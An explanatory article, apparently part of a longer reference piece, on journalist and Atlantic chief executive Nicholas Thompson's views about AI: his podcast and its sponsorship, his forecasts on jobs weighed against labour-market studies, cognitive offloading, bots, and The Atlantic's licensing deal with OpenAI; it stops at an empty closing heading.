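# Nicholas Thompson's views on the promise and risks of AI

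## Who is Nicholas Thompson, and where does he speak about AI?

Nicholas Thompson is an American journalist and media executive. He has been chief executive of The Atlantic, a magazine of politics and culture, since 2021, and was previously editor-in-chief of the technology magazine WIRED. He records a daily video about technology, hosts a podcast on artificial intelligence and gives talks. He has roughly two million followers across social media. Much of his commentary is about large language models, the AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

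Thompson gives his opinions on AI in interviews, panels and short videos rather than in a book or manifesto. These appearances are for different audiences, and some are sponsored, so it helps to know which job he is speaking from, and who is paying, before considering his opinions.

### From WIRED to The Atlantic

Thompson came to journalism more or less by elimination. He told Parker Molloy, in an autumn 2025 interview for *Running on AI*, that in his early twenties he had tried music, a technology company, political speechwriting and an environmental organisation. He also nearly went to law school and nearly pursued a doctorate in economics. The television programme 60 Minutes hired him early in his career and promptly fired him, a story he retold to Fortune (2025).

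He established himself as an editor at WIRED and then applied to The New Yorker. Its editor, David Remnick, turned him down for being too scattered, but hired him some months later on the condition that he only edit. Remnick then put him in charge of the iPad app, and later the website and the product and engineering team. Thompson told Molloy that this set him on the way to becoming a chief executive.

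According to a career summary published by the business podcast Masters of Scale, he also co-founded The Atavist, a publishing platform later sold to WordPress, and Speakeasy AI, a start-up for online discussion that was acquired by Amplica Labs.

Thompson's public thinking about AI starts with his return to WIRED as editor-in-chief in 2017. In an interview with The Verge, *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), he said he had turned to AI reporting early in that job, which was about five years before ChatGPT appeared. His own big stories of the period were about Facebook, though. He and the reporter Fred Vogelstein wrote two long investigations of the company, one in February 2018 about two years of crisis there and another in April 2019 about the fifteen months that followed.

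In a conversation from his WIRED years, published by the consulting firm Deloitte, Thompson said the magazine began by championing the technology industry, on the premise that whatever the industry brought would be good. Within a decade, he said, companies that had been outsiders became the most powerful on earth, and WIRED was challenging "a bunch of insiders with maybe too much power". Thompson calls his own stance tech enthusiasm, but much of his best-known reporting was about a technology company's failures.

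The Atlantic hired Thompson to turn its business around. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the magazine had made money from 2010 to 2017, then expanded quickly after Emerson Collective, the company run by the philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs, bought a majority stake. It has been profitable again since 2023. By September 2026 it had 1.6 million subscribers, according to Peter Kafka's *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. Thompson also has a commercial stake in how AI develops, because The Atlantic has licensed its archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he sits on the board of ProRata, a start-up that wants AI companies to share revenue with publishers.

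### What he does not control

Thompson heads The Atlantic, but he isn't responsible for what it publishes about AI. When Molloy asked how running the business side differed from editing, Thompson replied, "I have no idea what we're gonna publish today." He said the newsroom could run a bad review of his book or a story attacking the magazine's biggest advertisers, and he would have no say in it. He called this a firm rule of "church and state", an old newspaper phrase for keeping sales separate from reporting. In an interview with the software company Zight, he tied the rule to readers' trust and said, "I never meddle in the core part of the product."

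These are a chief executive's descriptions of his own restraint, so they prove little by themselves. The reporting line is better evidence. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief, reports to the board of directors rather than to Thompson and has his own close relationship with Powell Jobs, so he has little reason to take hints from the business side.

An Atlantic article praising AI or warning about it is not evidence of what Thompson thinks, and he does not speak for the magazine in his videos. But the business side decides whether to license the archive to an AI company, so it is fair to read his defence of such a deal as his own view.

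Thompson told Molloy that the editorial strategy was "maximally resilient to AI", because long reported stories by writers readers trust are harder to replace than generic copy. But he had first deferred to Goldberg, saying that if Goldberg chose to publish one story a year, he would build a business model around that.

### Videos, talks and a podcast

His oldest current outlet is "The Most Interesting Thing in Tech", a short video series he posts on LinkedIn. In each video, he picks a story from the day's technology news and gives his opinion of it. He is the only speaker, so the views are clearly his. He also writes a monthly newsletter with about 450,000 readers, but it recommends the best things he has read lately, so it records his reading more than his conclusions.

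Thompson has given talks in 35 American states and ten countries, often to people who want to know what AI will do to their trade. In a typical appearance, on 7 November 2023, he joined a panel at a public relations industry summit to discuss how that industry stood on the front line of AI's effects on society (Miller, 2023). He has also given interviews, including to Molloy, Kafka and The Verge. These tend to be the most useful material, since the interviewer can press him and he has room to qualify his answers.

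What Thompson says about a topic is good evidence of his view, but how often he raises it is weak evidence of how important he thinks it is. For the video series and the podcast named after it, he picks subjects that puzzle him or catch his curiosity, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. In April 2026 he gave one podcast episode to data centres in space and the next to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which doesn't imply that he considers the two subjects equally important. Similarly, a run of videos that never mentioned human extinction would be very weak evidence of how much the possibility worries him.

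The podcast needs even more care as a source for his views, because he mostly asks the questions. The first episode of Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, came out on 4 December 2024, and by November 2026 there were 48. The guests disagree with one another about nearly everything, so Thompson cannot agree with all of them. In the spring 2025 season he talked to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that current language models fall well short, and to Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, who described what happens if we get AI right. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why he thinks we should keep building AI even at the risk of annihilation. In October 2026 the guest was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

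The written episode notes can mislead too. The studio that makes the show published the notes for the Soares interview under its own name, so their opening suggestion that 2026 could be called "the year of AI doom" isn't evidence of Thompson's own verdict. His questions are only slightly better evidence. He and Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, discuss whether powerful AI should be restricted like nuclear weapons. A competent interviewer would raise that with an advocate of open-source AI whatever his own view. Other questions are part of the format. In autumn 2025 guests finished by describing the most interesting way they had used AI, and a year later by saying what they would do with an unlimited budget to invest in it. The passages worth quoting as Thompson's views are those where he argues with a guest or states a position outright.

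### Who pays for the podcast

The show is made by Atlantic Re:think, not by The Atlantic's newsroom. The design archive Fonts In Use describes Re:think as the magazine's creative marketing studio. The studio's other clients with an interest in AI include Google, for which it produced *Dialogues*, a magazine about AI and society, with Google's support.

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, has sponsored the podcast for most of its run. The first season's web links are in the sponsored section of The Atlantic's site, under an address containing "pwc-2024". In late 2025, Apple's podcast directory credited the firm as a co-creator, listing the show as Atlantic Re:think and PwC's *The Most Interesting Thing in A.I* (2024).

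PwC provided guests as well as funding. In two of the six episodes in the first season, the only guests were PwC staff. Dan Priest, the firm's chief AI officer in the United States, discussed how companies use AI to gain a competitive edge, and Scott Likens and Heather Horn later discussed AI and sustainability. Priest returned in June 2025 for an episode on the future of medicine with an executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly. Matt Wood, who runs technology and innovation at PwC, was the guest that October.

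PwC advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives finish an episode thinking they should adopt it soon, and the episodes with PwC's own people focus on roughly that theme. The sponsorship does not seem to have kept more pessimistic guests away. Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, opened the first PwC season, and the Bostrom episode, about whether AI will destroy the world, is labeled "Produced in collaboration with PwC". If the sponsorship has skewed anything, it is probably the share of airtime given to business adoption, which is another reason not to infer Thompson's priorities from the episode list.

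The arrangement loosened during 2026. PwC was credited in the trailer for the fourth season and in the episodes on space and with Bostrom, but not in the notes for the Altman interview or several other episodes that spring. By November, the published description of Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* included a notice that only some episodes have a supporting sponsor, named in the episode. The notes for the five episodes released between 14 October and 11 November list no sponsor. In September 2026, Kafka described both Thompson's videos and his podcasts as sponsored.

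Interests other than a sponsor's can also bear on an episode. In November 2025 Thompson's guest was Bill Gross, the founder of ProRata. The episode's notes call the company "a bold attempt" at a fair exchange with creators but don't mention Thompson's seat on its board.

### The dispute of October 2026

On 4 October 2026, Max Tani reported in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, for the news site Semafor, that the podcast had caused friction at the magazine. Staff complained that Thompson was landing top-tier guests, including Altman, and that "intentionally or not" this undercut the newsroom's own efforts to get them. Four people familiar with the situation told Semafor that the podcast had caused particular friction between Thompson and Goldberg.

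Two days later Simon Owens (2026), who writes a newsletter about the media industry, defended him in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, calling the whole thing "pretty harmless". Owens argued that Thompson makes the podcast entirely outside the newsroom and tells listeners so at the start of each episode. He has no influence over coverage and gets no advance warning of the magazine's biggest stories. The sponsorship revenue goes back into the company. Owens added that employers will have to get used to staff who build a personal following, and that Thompson has earned some leeway by helping to steer The Atlantic through a hard period for the press.

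In the passage Owens quotes from Semafor, the staff complained that Thompson competes with them for interviews. Altman gives only so many long interviews, and an hour with Thompson may be an hour that an Atlantic reporter doesn't get. The staff did not accuse Thompson of steering the newsroom, which is the charge most of this answers. The separation between business and newsroom doesn't reduce the competition and may even make it worse, since neither side can tell the other whom to book. Owens's point about the money is a good reply to any suspicion that Thompson is enriching himself, but it also means that the magazine now earns revenue from its chief executive's conversations with the industry its reporters cover, including one at the offices of a company with which he does business.

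The quarrel matters less to anyone trying to work out what Thompson believes than it does to insiders. It is about access and territory, and the complaints Owens quotes do not accuse Thompson of going easy on a guest or misstating his views.

The Atlantic states its public position in the show's description, which presents the podcast as coming from the magazine's chief executive and "produced independently of The Atlantic's editorial staff". The description in the show's feed did not include that wording in June 2026 but did by November. The notes for individual episodes, such as the Soares interview of 21 October, carried the same line. The magazine may have added it before or after the Semafor story, but by Owens's account, Thompson was already making the same disclosure aloud in early October.

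## What does he think AI will do for people, their jobs and their thinking?

Thompson's case for AI's benefits rests largely on his own use of it. In *How to be a (Rational!) Techno-Enthusiast w/ Nicholas Thompson*, a TechStuff podcast interview from 15 January 2025, he described telling a model what he had eaten and what workout he had run the day before, then asking what to do before the next one. He also had hopes for tools that barely exist yet, such as a "digital twin", a computer model of his own body. It might predict whether consuming 500 calories an hour for five hours during an ultramarathon would make him sick, which he can't find out in advance because nobody runs fifty miles in training for a fifty-mile race.

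From this he drew the rule that AI is useful when the model is better than the best human available and a fast answer that is 95% accurate is good enough. Dinner meets both conditions because Thompson has no nutritionist at home, the model knows far more about food than he does, and a recommendation to eat protein he doesn't need would do little harm. By the same rule, AI is a poor choice where the 5% of errors could do serious damage.

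### The research assistant

His best worked example comes from *The Running Ground*, his October 2025 book about running and his father. The book includes a section on Bobbi Gibb, the first woman to run the Boston Marathon and the mother of a high school friend of his. Thompson had interviewed her several times over the years. He wrote perhaps 3,000 words about her, then gave a language model the draft and all the interviews. He asked it whether anything in the draft was inaccurate or unfair, and whether she had said anything better than the quotes he had picked. The model suggested several quotes to add.

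He did the same with his father's diaries. As he told Molloy in autumn 2025, he would upload 50,000 words of material along with the 600 words he had written from it, then ask whether the 600 misrepresented or contradicted the 50,000 and whether there were better quotes. The answer took 15 seconds, and he reckoned a human assistant would need 15 hours. He put the most personal material into NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, and less personal material into Claude or ChatGPT.

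Thompson read the sources, decided what mattered and wrote a draft before asking the model only to find what he had missed. He could check a bad suggestion against the transcript in a minute, which is why the task fits the 95% rule. The risk is that if the model finds nothing missing, he takes that as proof that the draft is sound.

He also found limits. In the January interview he said the model was better at spotting unfairness than at catching factual errors or deciding where in the manuscript a new passage should go. By the autumn he was calling AI the best fact-checking tool journalism has ever had. The models had improved in between, but he may also have been speaking more loosely, since checking a draft against notes is only part of fact-checking and the notes can be wrong. He relied on his human editor at Random House to help choose which of up to eight profiles of runners to cut.

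He didn't let AI write any of the book's sentences. He told Molloy that doing so would be "unethical and wrong and bad practice", and that AI is "a crappy writer". The second reason is a judgement on the models of 2025, so better models could overturn it, but the ethical objection would still apply.

### What he expects for jobs

In January 2025 Thompson was wondering, as a chief executive, whether to hire people with many skills rather than narrow specialists. In January 2026 he forecast a modest gain in productivity across the wider economy, with job losses in customer service and possible losses in engineering and media. He also thought there was less work for people in their twenties, but expected that to reverse within two to three years.

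On 25 March 2026 he spoke at Washington University in St. Louis. *CEO of The Atlantic encourages “engaged optimism” about AI in WashU talk*, in the campus newspaper Student Life, describes a talk built around 11 questions about AI and six principles to follow. He set out the arguments on both sides of disputed questions, such as how powerful AI will get and whether it will make people smarter or dumber.

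He was more definite about careers. He argued that early evidence had not shown AI causing mass unemployment among people starting out, though hiring was down in some fields, including engineering and media. He told the students that these fields offered them the most opportunity. A chart of the professions likely to see the most churn had alarmed some undergraduates. Thompson answered that they probably do want to work close to AI, "because that's where the action is". He said that people who are 20 now will be "the kings of this".

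### How the forecast is holding up

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study revised in August 2026. Thompson knows the study. Erik Brynjolfsson was a guest on his podcast that May, and the episode notes from Atlantic Re:think list it among the topics.

The economists used payroll records from the company ADP, which cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of the work that a language model could affect. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations with people of the same age in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

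The 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, not a 19% fall in employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, since November 2022, young people's employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. The first group is therefore at about 89% of its original size and the second at about 110%, which puts the first about 19% behind the second. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

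So far this fits Thompson's account fairly well. The economists found no widespread displacement across the economy, and the gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. His predicted reversal looks less secure, because the gap has widened from 15% in the data to July 2025. His deadline is still more than a year away, though, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

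It is also unclear how much of this AI has caused. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance claims to find that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off after the launch. They suspect the cause was interest rates, which began climbing that spring. The additional effect after ChatGPT's launch looked large in their model, but it almost disappeared once they allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to interest rates.

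The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already answered a version of this argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but thought them a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In August they added that the gap had kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also conceded that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and that their payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

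The two teams are partly measuring different things. Unemployment insurance mostly covers people who have lost a job, and a graduate whom nobody hires may never file a claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, again with gaps that opened before ChatGPT. But those job records stop in December 2024, and the Stanford gap has grown since. Most plausibly, something other than AI started the decline, and AI may now be prolonging it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) cites declines among young workers in both the United States and Sweden but calls the evidence contested.

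The November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US covers office work as a whole. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment and found that actual employment, at 31.9 million, was about 1.5 million below it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, most of the missing workers are people employers never hired.

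The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and got a figure twice as large. Neither figure measures jobs lost to AI, and according to the November report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. The report's figures on job adverts are more relevant to Thompson's forecast. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it barely moved.

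The evidence for his claims about particular trades is uneven. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk rose in office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, but that rise also began before ChatGPT. For media, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Among engineers, new entrants look worst off. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported data suggesting that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

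On productivity, "modest" may be too cautious. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that the core white-collar industries had increased their output for three years while their employment shrank. Levanon argues that these industries have driven a surge in productivity across the whole economy. But higher output from fewer people doesn't show that AI was the cause, because firms that hired too many people in 2021 could produce the same pattern by cutting staff. Some people in the AI industry are more cautious than Thompson about the effect on jobs. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, the economist in its title, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". McCrory works for a company that sells AI, so he isn't neutral.

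Whether Thompson's advice to "work close to AI" is good depends on what "close" means. In the payroll data, young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where workers use it more to complement what they do, employment was flat or rising, though experienced workers gained most. Freelance work shows a similar split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%. Frank and colleagues also found that graduates whose courses covered more of the work language models can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. That is the best evidence for Thompson's advice, although it leaves out anyone who found no job within three years.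 A student who learns to direct these systems is probably following the advice well, but one who trains for a task the systems already do cheaply is not.

The reversal he predicts faces another difficulty. The Stanford economists found the declines among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. Employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. People need a first job to get that practice, so if employers keep passing over junior workers, skill with AI tools may not be enough to bring the jobs back as soon as he expects.

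### Cognitive offloading

Thompson worries that people who do have work will practice their mental skills less. At Washington University, he compared these skills to muscles and said they weaken each time a person hands a task to AI. He called this "a huge risk" when the skill is thinking itself, or "working through the stuff that matters".

Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading". Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as examples, and note that people generally welcome the help but worry about what it does to their minds. Thompson's warning is more serious than worries about those tools because a language model can take over reasoning as well as arithmetic.

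A recent medical study gives the muscle comparison some support. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

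The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it, and spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from solving a logical problem. The study makes Thompson's worry more credible but doesn't show that chatbots weaken reasoning. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, describes growing evidence of such harm but adds that it is avoidable.

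Thompson advises people to keep doing the thinking themselves. He writes his own sentences and takes the hardest editorial choices to a person rather than to AI. He also makes time away from screens. When a TechStuff host read him a warning by the novelist David Foster Wallace, who thought screen entertainment was all right in low doses, Thompson said he would "probably go for medium doses" but that people have to disconnect. He tries hard to keep his children off their phones, spends time in the mountains and wants as few distractions as possible during a workout. The WashU Office of Public Scholarship, which hosted the March talk, advertised a related theme, that young adults should hone the parts of human intelligence that AI can't reproduce because these will become more valuable.

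All this is in tension with his other advice, to use AI a great deal. "If you don't use them, use them," he told the students, and added that the tools are "fools" that still make things up constantly. His answer is to choose which tasks to hand over rather than to use AI less. He doesn't favor refusing it altogether because, as he told TechStuff, it won't go away and the people who refuse it will miss the chance to shape it.

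That answer is coherent, and the book shows that it can work. But Thompson had decades of experience writing and editing before he asked a model to check his draft, and most 20-year-olds don't. His 95% rule won't protect them either, because it only concerns whether the answer is good enough. A fast answer that is 95% right would be good enough for many student essays, but the student would learn very little from it.

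Employers, including Thompson, also put pressure on people to use AI. He told Student Life that he doesn't require staff at The Atlantic to use it, but that his "strong preference is that everybody uses it a lot". He said anyone who doesn't will probably be inefficient and have "a hard time here". Employees who want to maintain a skill by doing the work more slowly without AI have to consider that risk too.

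## What does he say about misinformation, concentrated power and regulation?

Thompson has said less about misinformation than one might expect from the head of a magazine. He rarely mentions deepfakes, the fabricated images and recordings that AI makes easy to produce. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI* lists an episode on them from 11 December 2024, but the expert on voice-cloning scams and fake nude images is his guest, the cybersecurity specialist Eva Galperin. Thompson is more bothered by not knowing who or what is speaking.

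### Bots and imitations

Thompson gave his strongest warning about bots to the political scientist Ian Bremmer on GZERO World's *Big Tech's Big Future* (17 January 2025), soon after Meta had experimented with AI-generated profiles. GZERO Media's *Dystopian AI future* quotes him describing a future in which people can't tell a person from a bot, and the bot knows more about them than they do. "The bot does not love you but does want your money," he said, and it gets the money by making you feel loved. He was adapting David Foster Wallace's line about screen entertainment, a line he had praised on TechStuff that same week.

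By summer 2026 this had become a business problem for Thompson. He told Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, that he was starting to worry about losing the readers who arrive from social media. He wondered what the point of X or Threads would be once users have "no idea who is who".

In the TechStuff interview, Thompson said he had asked Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to improve very fast, how long serious publications would keep their advantage over machines. Aschenbrenner said three years. If that is right, Thompson said, "a guy in Macedonia" will be able to ask for a magazine just like The Atlantic and have it in two seconds. He had used Macedonia as an example before, in July 2024, when he complained to The Verge that Facebook's news feed let somebody there start a publication called The Verge, with an extra Z on the end, and gave it the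 same weight as the real one.

Thompson doesn't accept the three-year figure. He told TechStuff that AI was "terrible" at style and voice, and that no bot would get Ukrainian fighters to talk honestly, as the Atlantic writer Robert Worth had just done in person. His point about style depends on the models of early 2025, while his point about reporting should last longer. But an imitator can rewrite Worth's article once it's published, and plenty of readers may not notice or care.

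He seemed to see this in the Verge interview. He said AI content was bad, but worried that it could become good and that search engines could no longer find real work among "billions of spin-offs". He called that one of the most existential problems. His fallback was to reach readers directly through apps, newsletters and, to his amusement, print. The Atlantic has since increased its number of print issues, and he told Aspen Digital that AI is unlikely to disrupt the US Postal Service.

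He is wary of using government to stop manipulation. In December 2024 he told Masters of Scale that TikTok was toxic for young people, and that the security experts he trusts are sure China would use it to sway American opinion in a conflict over Taiwan. He still opposed a ban, because he thinks a country that values free speech should answer propaganda with more speech and talk openly about the algorithm's biases. This position is respectable but fits badly with his prediction about bots. Answering speech with speech works best when people know who is talking, and if one side can produce a million bots that pass for people, the other side's replies may go unnoticed.

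### How answer engines take away readers

He says much more about what AI does to publishers. Under the old arrangement, Google copied a publisher's pages into its index and answered readers' questions with a list of links. When a reader clicked on a link to The Atlantic, the magazine could show an advertisement or ask for a subscription. An answer engine also draws on the publisher's pages, but it writes the answer itself. The reader gets what they wanted without visiting the publisher's site, so the publisher loses the advertising and the chance to sell a subscription.

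In January 2025 Thompson told TechStuff that more of The Atlantic's readers came from search than from any other source. After ChatGPT came out, the magazine's staff tried to estimate how many of those readers it could lose. They took the top hundred Google queries that led to the site, plus a random sample of rarer ones, and asked whether people would stop making each search if they had a perfect chatbot. They expected to lose searches like "What is the meaning of life", which used to lead people to an article by the columnist Arthur Brooks, but to keep searches for The Atlantic by name, which come from the people most likely to subscribe. They therefore predicted that traffic would fall much more steeply than subscriptions.

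That has held up so far, slightly better than he expected. In summer 2026 he said the number of subscribers coming from search had not yet fallen, "to my great surprise". Google still sent the magazine people who typed "Atlantic coverage of Iran", but the magazine was losing those who asked what had happened in Iran that day.

The Atlantic is lucky that most of its revenue comes from subscriptions. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, reported a 40% fall in Google search traffic over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Digiday. It still made more money than the year before, partly because less of its digital revenue now depends on visits. A small local paper without a famous name or another source of income would have a harder time.

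### The deal with OpenAI

In Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, Thompson said AI companies scraped The Atlantic's data "clearly in violation of our terms of service" and probably of copyright law, then built products that compete with the magazine. His own history of the Cold War, *The Hawk and the Dove*, was also in the training data for Meta's Llama models, and he told The Verge that it felt like a violation.

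Nevertheless, on 29 May 2024 The Atlantic announced a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) described it as one of a growing number of deals by publishers who preferred quick money to a lawsuit. The deal let OpenAI train models on The Atlantic's archive for two years in return for a sum that Thompson can't disclose. The Atlantic also got credits to build with OpenAI's technology, links in OpenAI's planned search product and a way to report problems with those links.

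Thompson gave The Verge several reasons for The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI. The money mattered for 2024 and 2025, but he cared more about influencing AI search while its designers were still deciding how much text to show and where to put the links. In OpenAI's *Enhancing news in ChatGPT with The Atlantic*, he called searching with AI models "one of the fundamental ways" people would navigate the web. If so, he thought, The Atlantic should appear in the results. OpenAI did not guarantee it any traffic.

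Many of Thompson's journalists were furious about the deal. The union protested, and the magazine published an article calling it a "devil's bargain". On TechStuff, Thompson said that the critics distrusted OpenAI and thought the exchange unfair, but he was "one hundred percent" sure the deal was good for The Atlantic and for journalism.

He thought two arguments had changed some minds. The first was that Atlantic articles had already been scraped and copied all over the web, so it was too late to keep the magazine's work from OpenAI. The second concerned publishers ruined by their deals with Facebook, which some people had cited as a warning. Thompson replied that Facebook advertising was The Atlantic's main way of winning subscribers, so publishers only needed to avoid bad deals.

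Both are good arguments against refusing on principle, but neither shows that this deal was a good one. An obvious worry is that OpenAI could benefit from the archive and then not renew the deal. Thompson's answer was a clause that stops OpenAI from training models on the text after the two years end. That protects the articles themselves, but a later model may still learn some of what they contain from an earlier model's output.

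He also chose a short deal because he expected training data to become more valuable, especially if The New York Times won its copyright suit against OpenAI. By January 2025 reported prices had fallen substantially, and he admitted that in hindsight he might have signed for five years.

This weakens another of his arguments, that deals like his help The Times. One question in an American fair use case is whether the new use harms the market for the old work, and a paid licence is evidence that a market exists. But the licence also sets a price that others can cite. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that today's prices and deal structures will be hard to change once they become normal. If early sellers accept too little, the rest of the industry may be stuck with low prices.

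The Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, has taken the other course by suing. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, he accuses AI companies of making choices that "violate settled law" and threaten the viability of creative work. But his newsroom uses AI, and he says the technology can do a great deal of good. He and Thompson largely agree about what AI companies have done wrong but differ over tactics. Their tactics are closer than they look, because Thompson has kept the right to sue and says The Atlantic is party to a different lawsuit.

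In September 2026 Thompson discussed with Kafka what the deal "has and hasn't delivered", according to the episode's description. He told Aspen Digital that summer that The Atlantic had "a terrific partnership with OpenAI" in which the two sides talk about attribution and sending readers back to publishers. But he called one-time payments secondary and still described a system fair to both sides as a goal. The deal seems to have brought in money and access, but not the lasting arrangement he hoped it would lead to.

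### Paying by the answer

Thompson likes ProRata's arrangement best, and when he recommended it on TechStuff he said that he sits on the company's board. ProRata's software estimates how much of an AI answer came from each source and divides the money accordingly. Thompson compared it to ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters.

Thompson used his own book, *The Hawk and the Dove*, as an example. If OpenAI earns one cent from an answer and 1% of that answer derives from the book, he would get some fraction of a hundredth of a cent. His later example on Masters of Scale implies that the fraction is half, since a source that supplies 6% of an answer there receives 3% of the revenue. The book would then earn one two-hundredth of a cent per answer, or a dollar from 20,000 such answers.

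No author will live on that, but a magazine with an archive going back to 1857 might collect a useful sum from enough answers. Working out the 1% is harder. When a search tool fetches particular articles and writes from them, its sources can be identified. When a model answers from what it learned in training, there is no list of sources, so the percentage is an estimate that publishers and AI companies will both have reason to dispute.

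The Atlantic has also announced a partnership with Parallel, whose agents search the web for their users. Parallel divides payments using what Thompson calls "Shapley Math", named after a game theory method that credits each contributor with the average amount it adds across every possible order of contributors. For example, an answer might be worth eight cents with either of two articles and ten cents with both. Each article adds eight cents if it comes first and two if it comes second, so each gets credit for five.

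That is fair if two reporters did the work separately. But if the second article is a rewrite of the first, the copyist gets half the credit, and the imitation Atlantic is paid for copying. A good system would have to recognise who found the facts, and current law is of little use here. At the Aspen Digital meeting of publishers and technology companies, Francesca Barber of Politico pointed out that copyright protects expression but not the underlying facts.

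None of these schemes works unless the AI companies join. In his Nieman Lab forecast, *The year AI companies pay for the value of publishing*, Thompson predicted that one major company would adopt a fair exchange in 2026. Parallel isn't a major company, and OpenAI has ruled out paying each time its software visits a page. Thompson still expects such payments to survive for visits by AI agents, the programs that browse on a user's behalf.

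### Who has the power

Thompson thinks publishers have less leverage over AI companies than they had over Google and Facebook, partly because the AI companies "all think that their ultimate value is going to be infinity". The Atlantic first asked bots to stay out by posting a file, which he compared to a no-trespassing sign that nobody obeyed. It now blocks them with tools from the internet company Cloudflare. However, a publisher can't block Google entirely without disappearing from search. Antitrust law is meant to restrain powerful companies, but it also makes it hard for publishers to bargain together. Thompson told The Verge that it forbids him to agree on terms with the head of Vox Media.

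Thompson told Masters of Scale in December 2024 that concentration in technology generally was "definitely not a good thing" but followed from network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. He added that a giant company can more easily get regulations written its way and buy its competitors. In GZERO Media's *Have governments lost control of the digital world?*, he expected technology firms in the United States and China to gain power as their governments lost it, although governments could still push for transparency about algorithms.

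Network effects explain Facebook's dominance better than they explain concentration in AI, because a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it. The cost of chips and data probably does more to keep newcomers out, and Thompson's examples fit that explanation. In the same interview he attributed Nvidia's market power to its being the one supplier of AI chips, while he thought OpenAI's lead over its rivals was shrinking every six months. This makes concentration look less inevitable than he suggested, at least among the companies that build models.

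Thompson doesn't expect good intentions to restrain AI companies. He said Silicon Valley's idealism is real but fades as money arrives and people "start to compete about the size of their yachts". He thought OpenAI was turning into a company like any other. Anthropic, whose founders thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, had impressed him by sticking to its principles, and he was keen to see whether that would last.

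Open-source AI, which outsiders can download and adapt, is one possible counterweight. Thompson called Meta's Llama "wonderful" in that interview, though he couldn't see how Meta would make money from it. When he talks about sharing AI's gains, he mostly means paying the people whose work trained the models. That would help writers and publishers but do little for a customer service worker who loses a job to a chatbot.

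### China and the California bill

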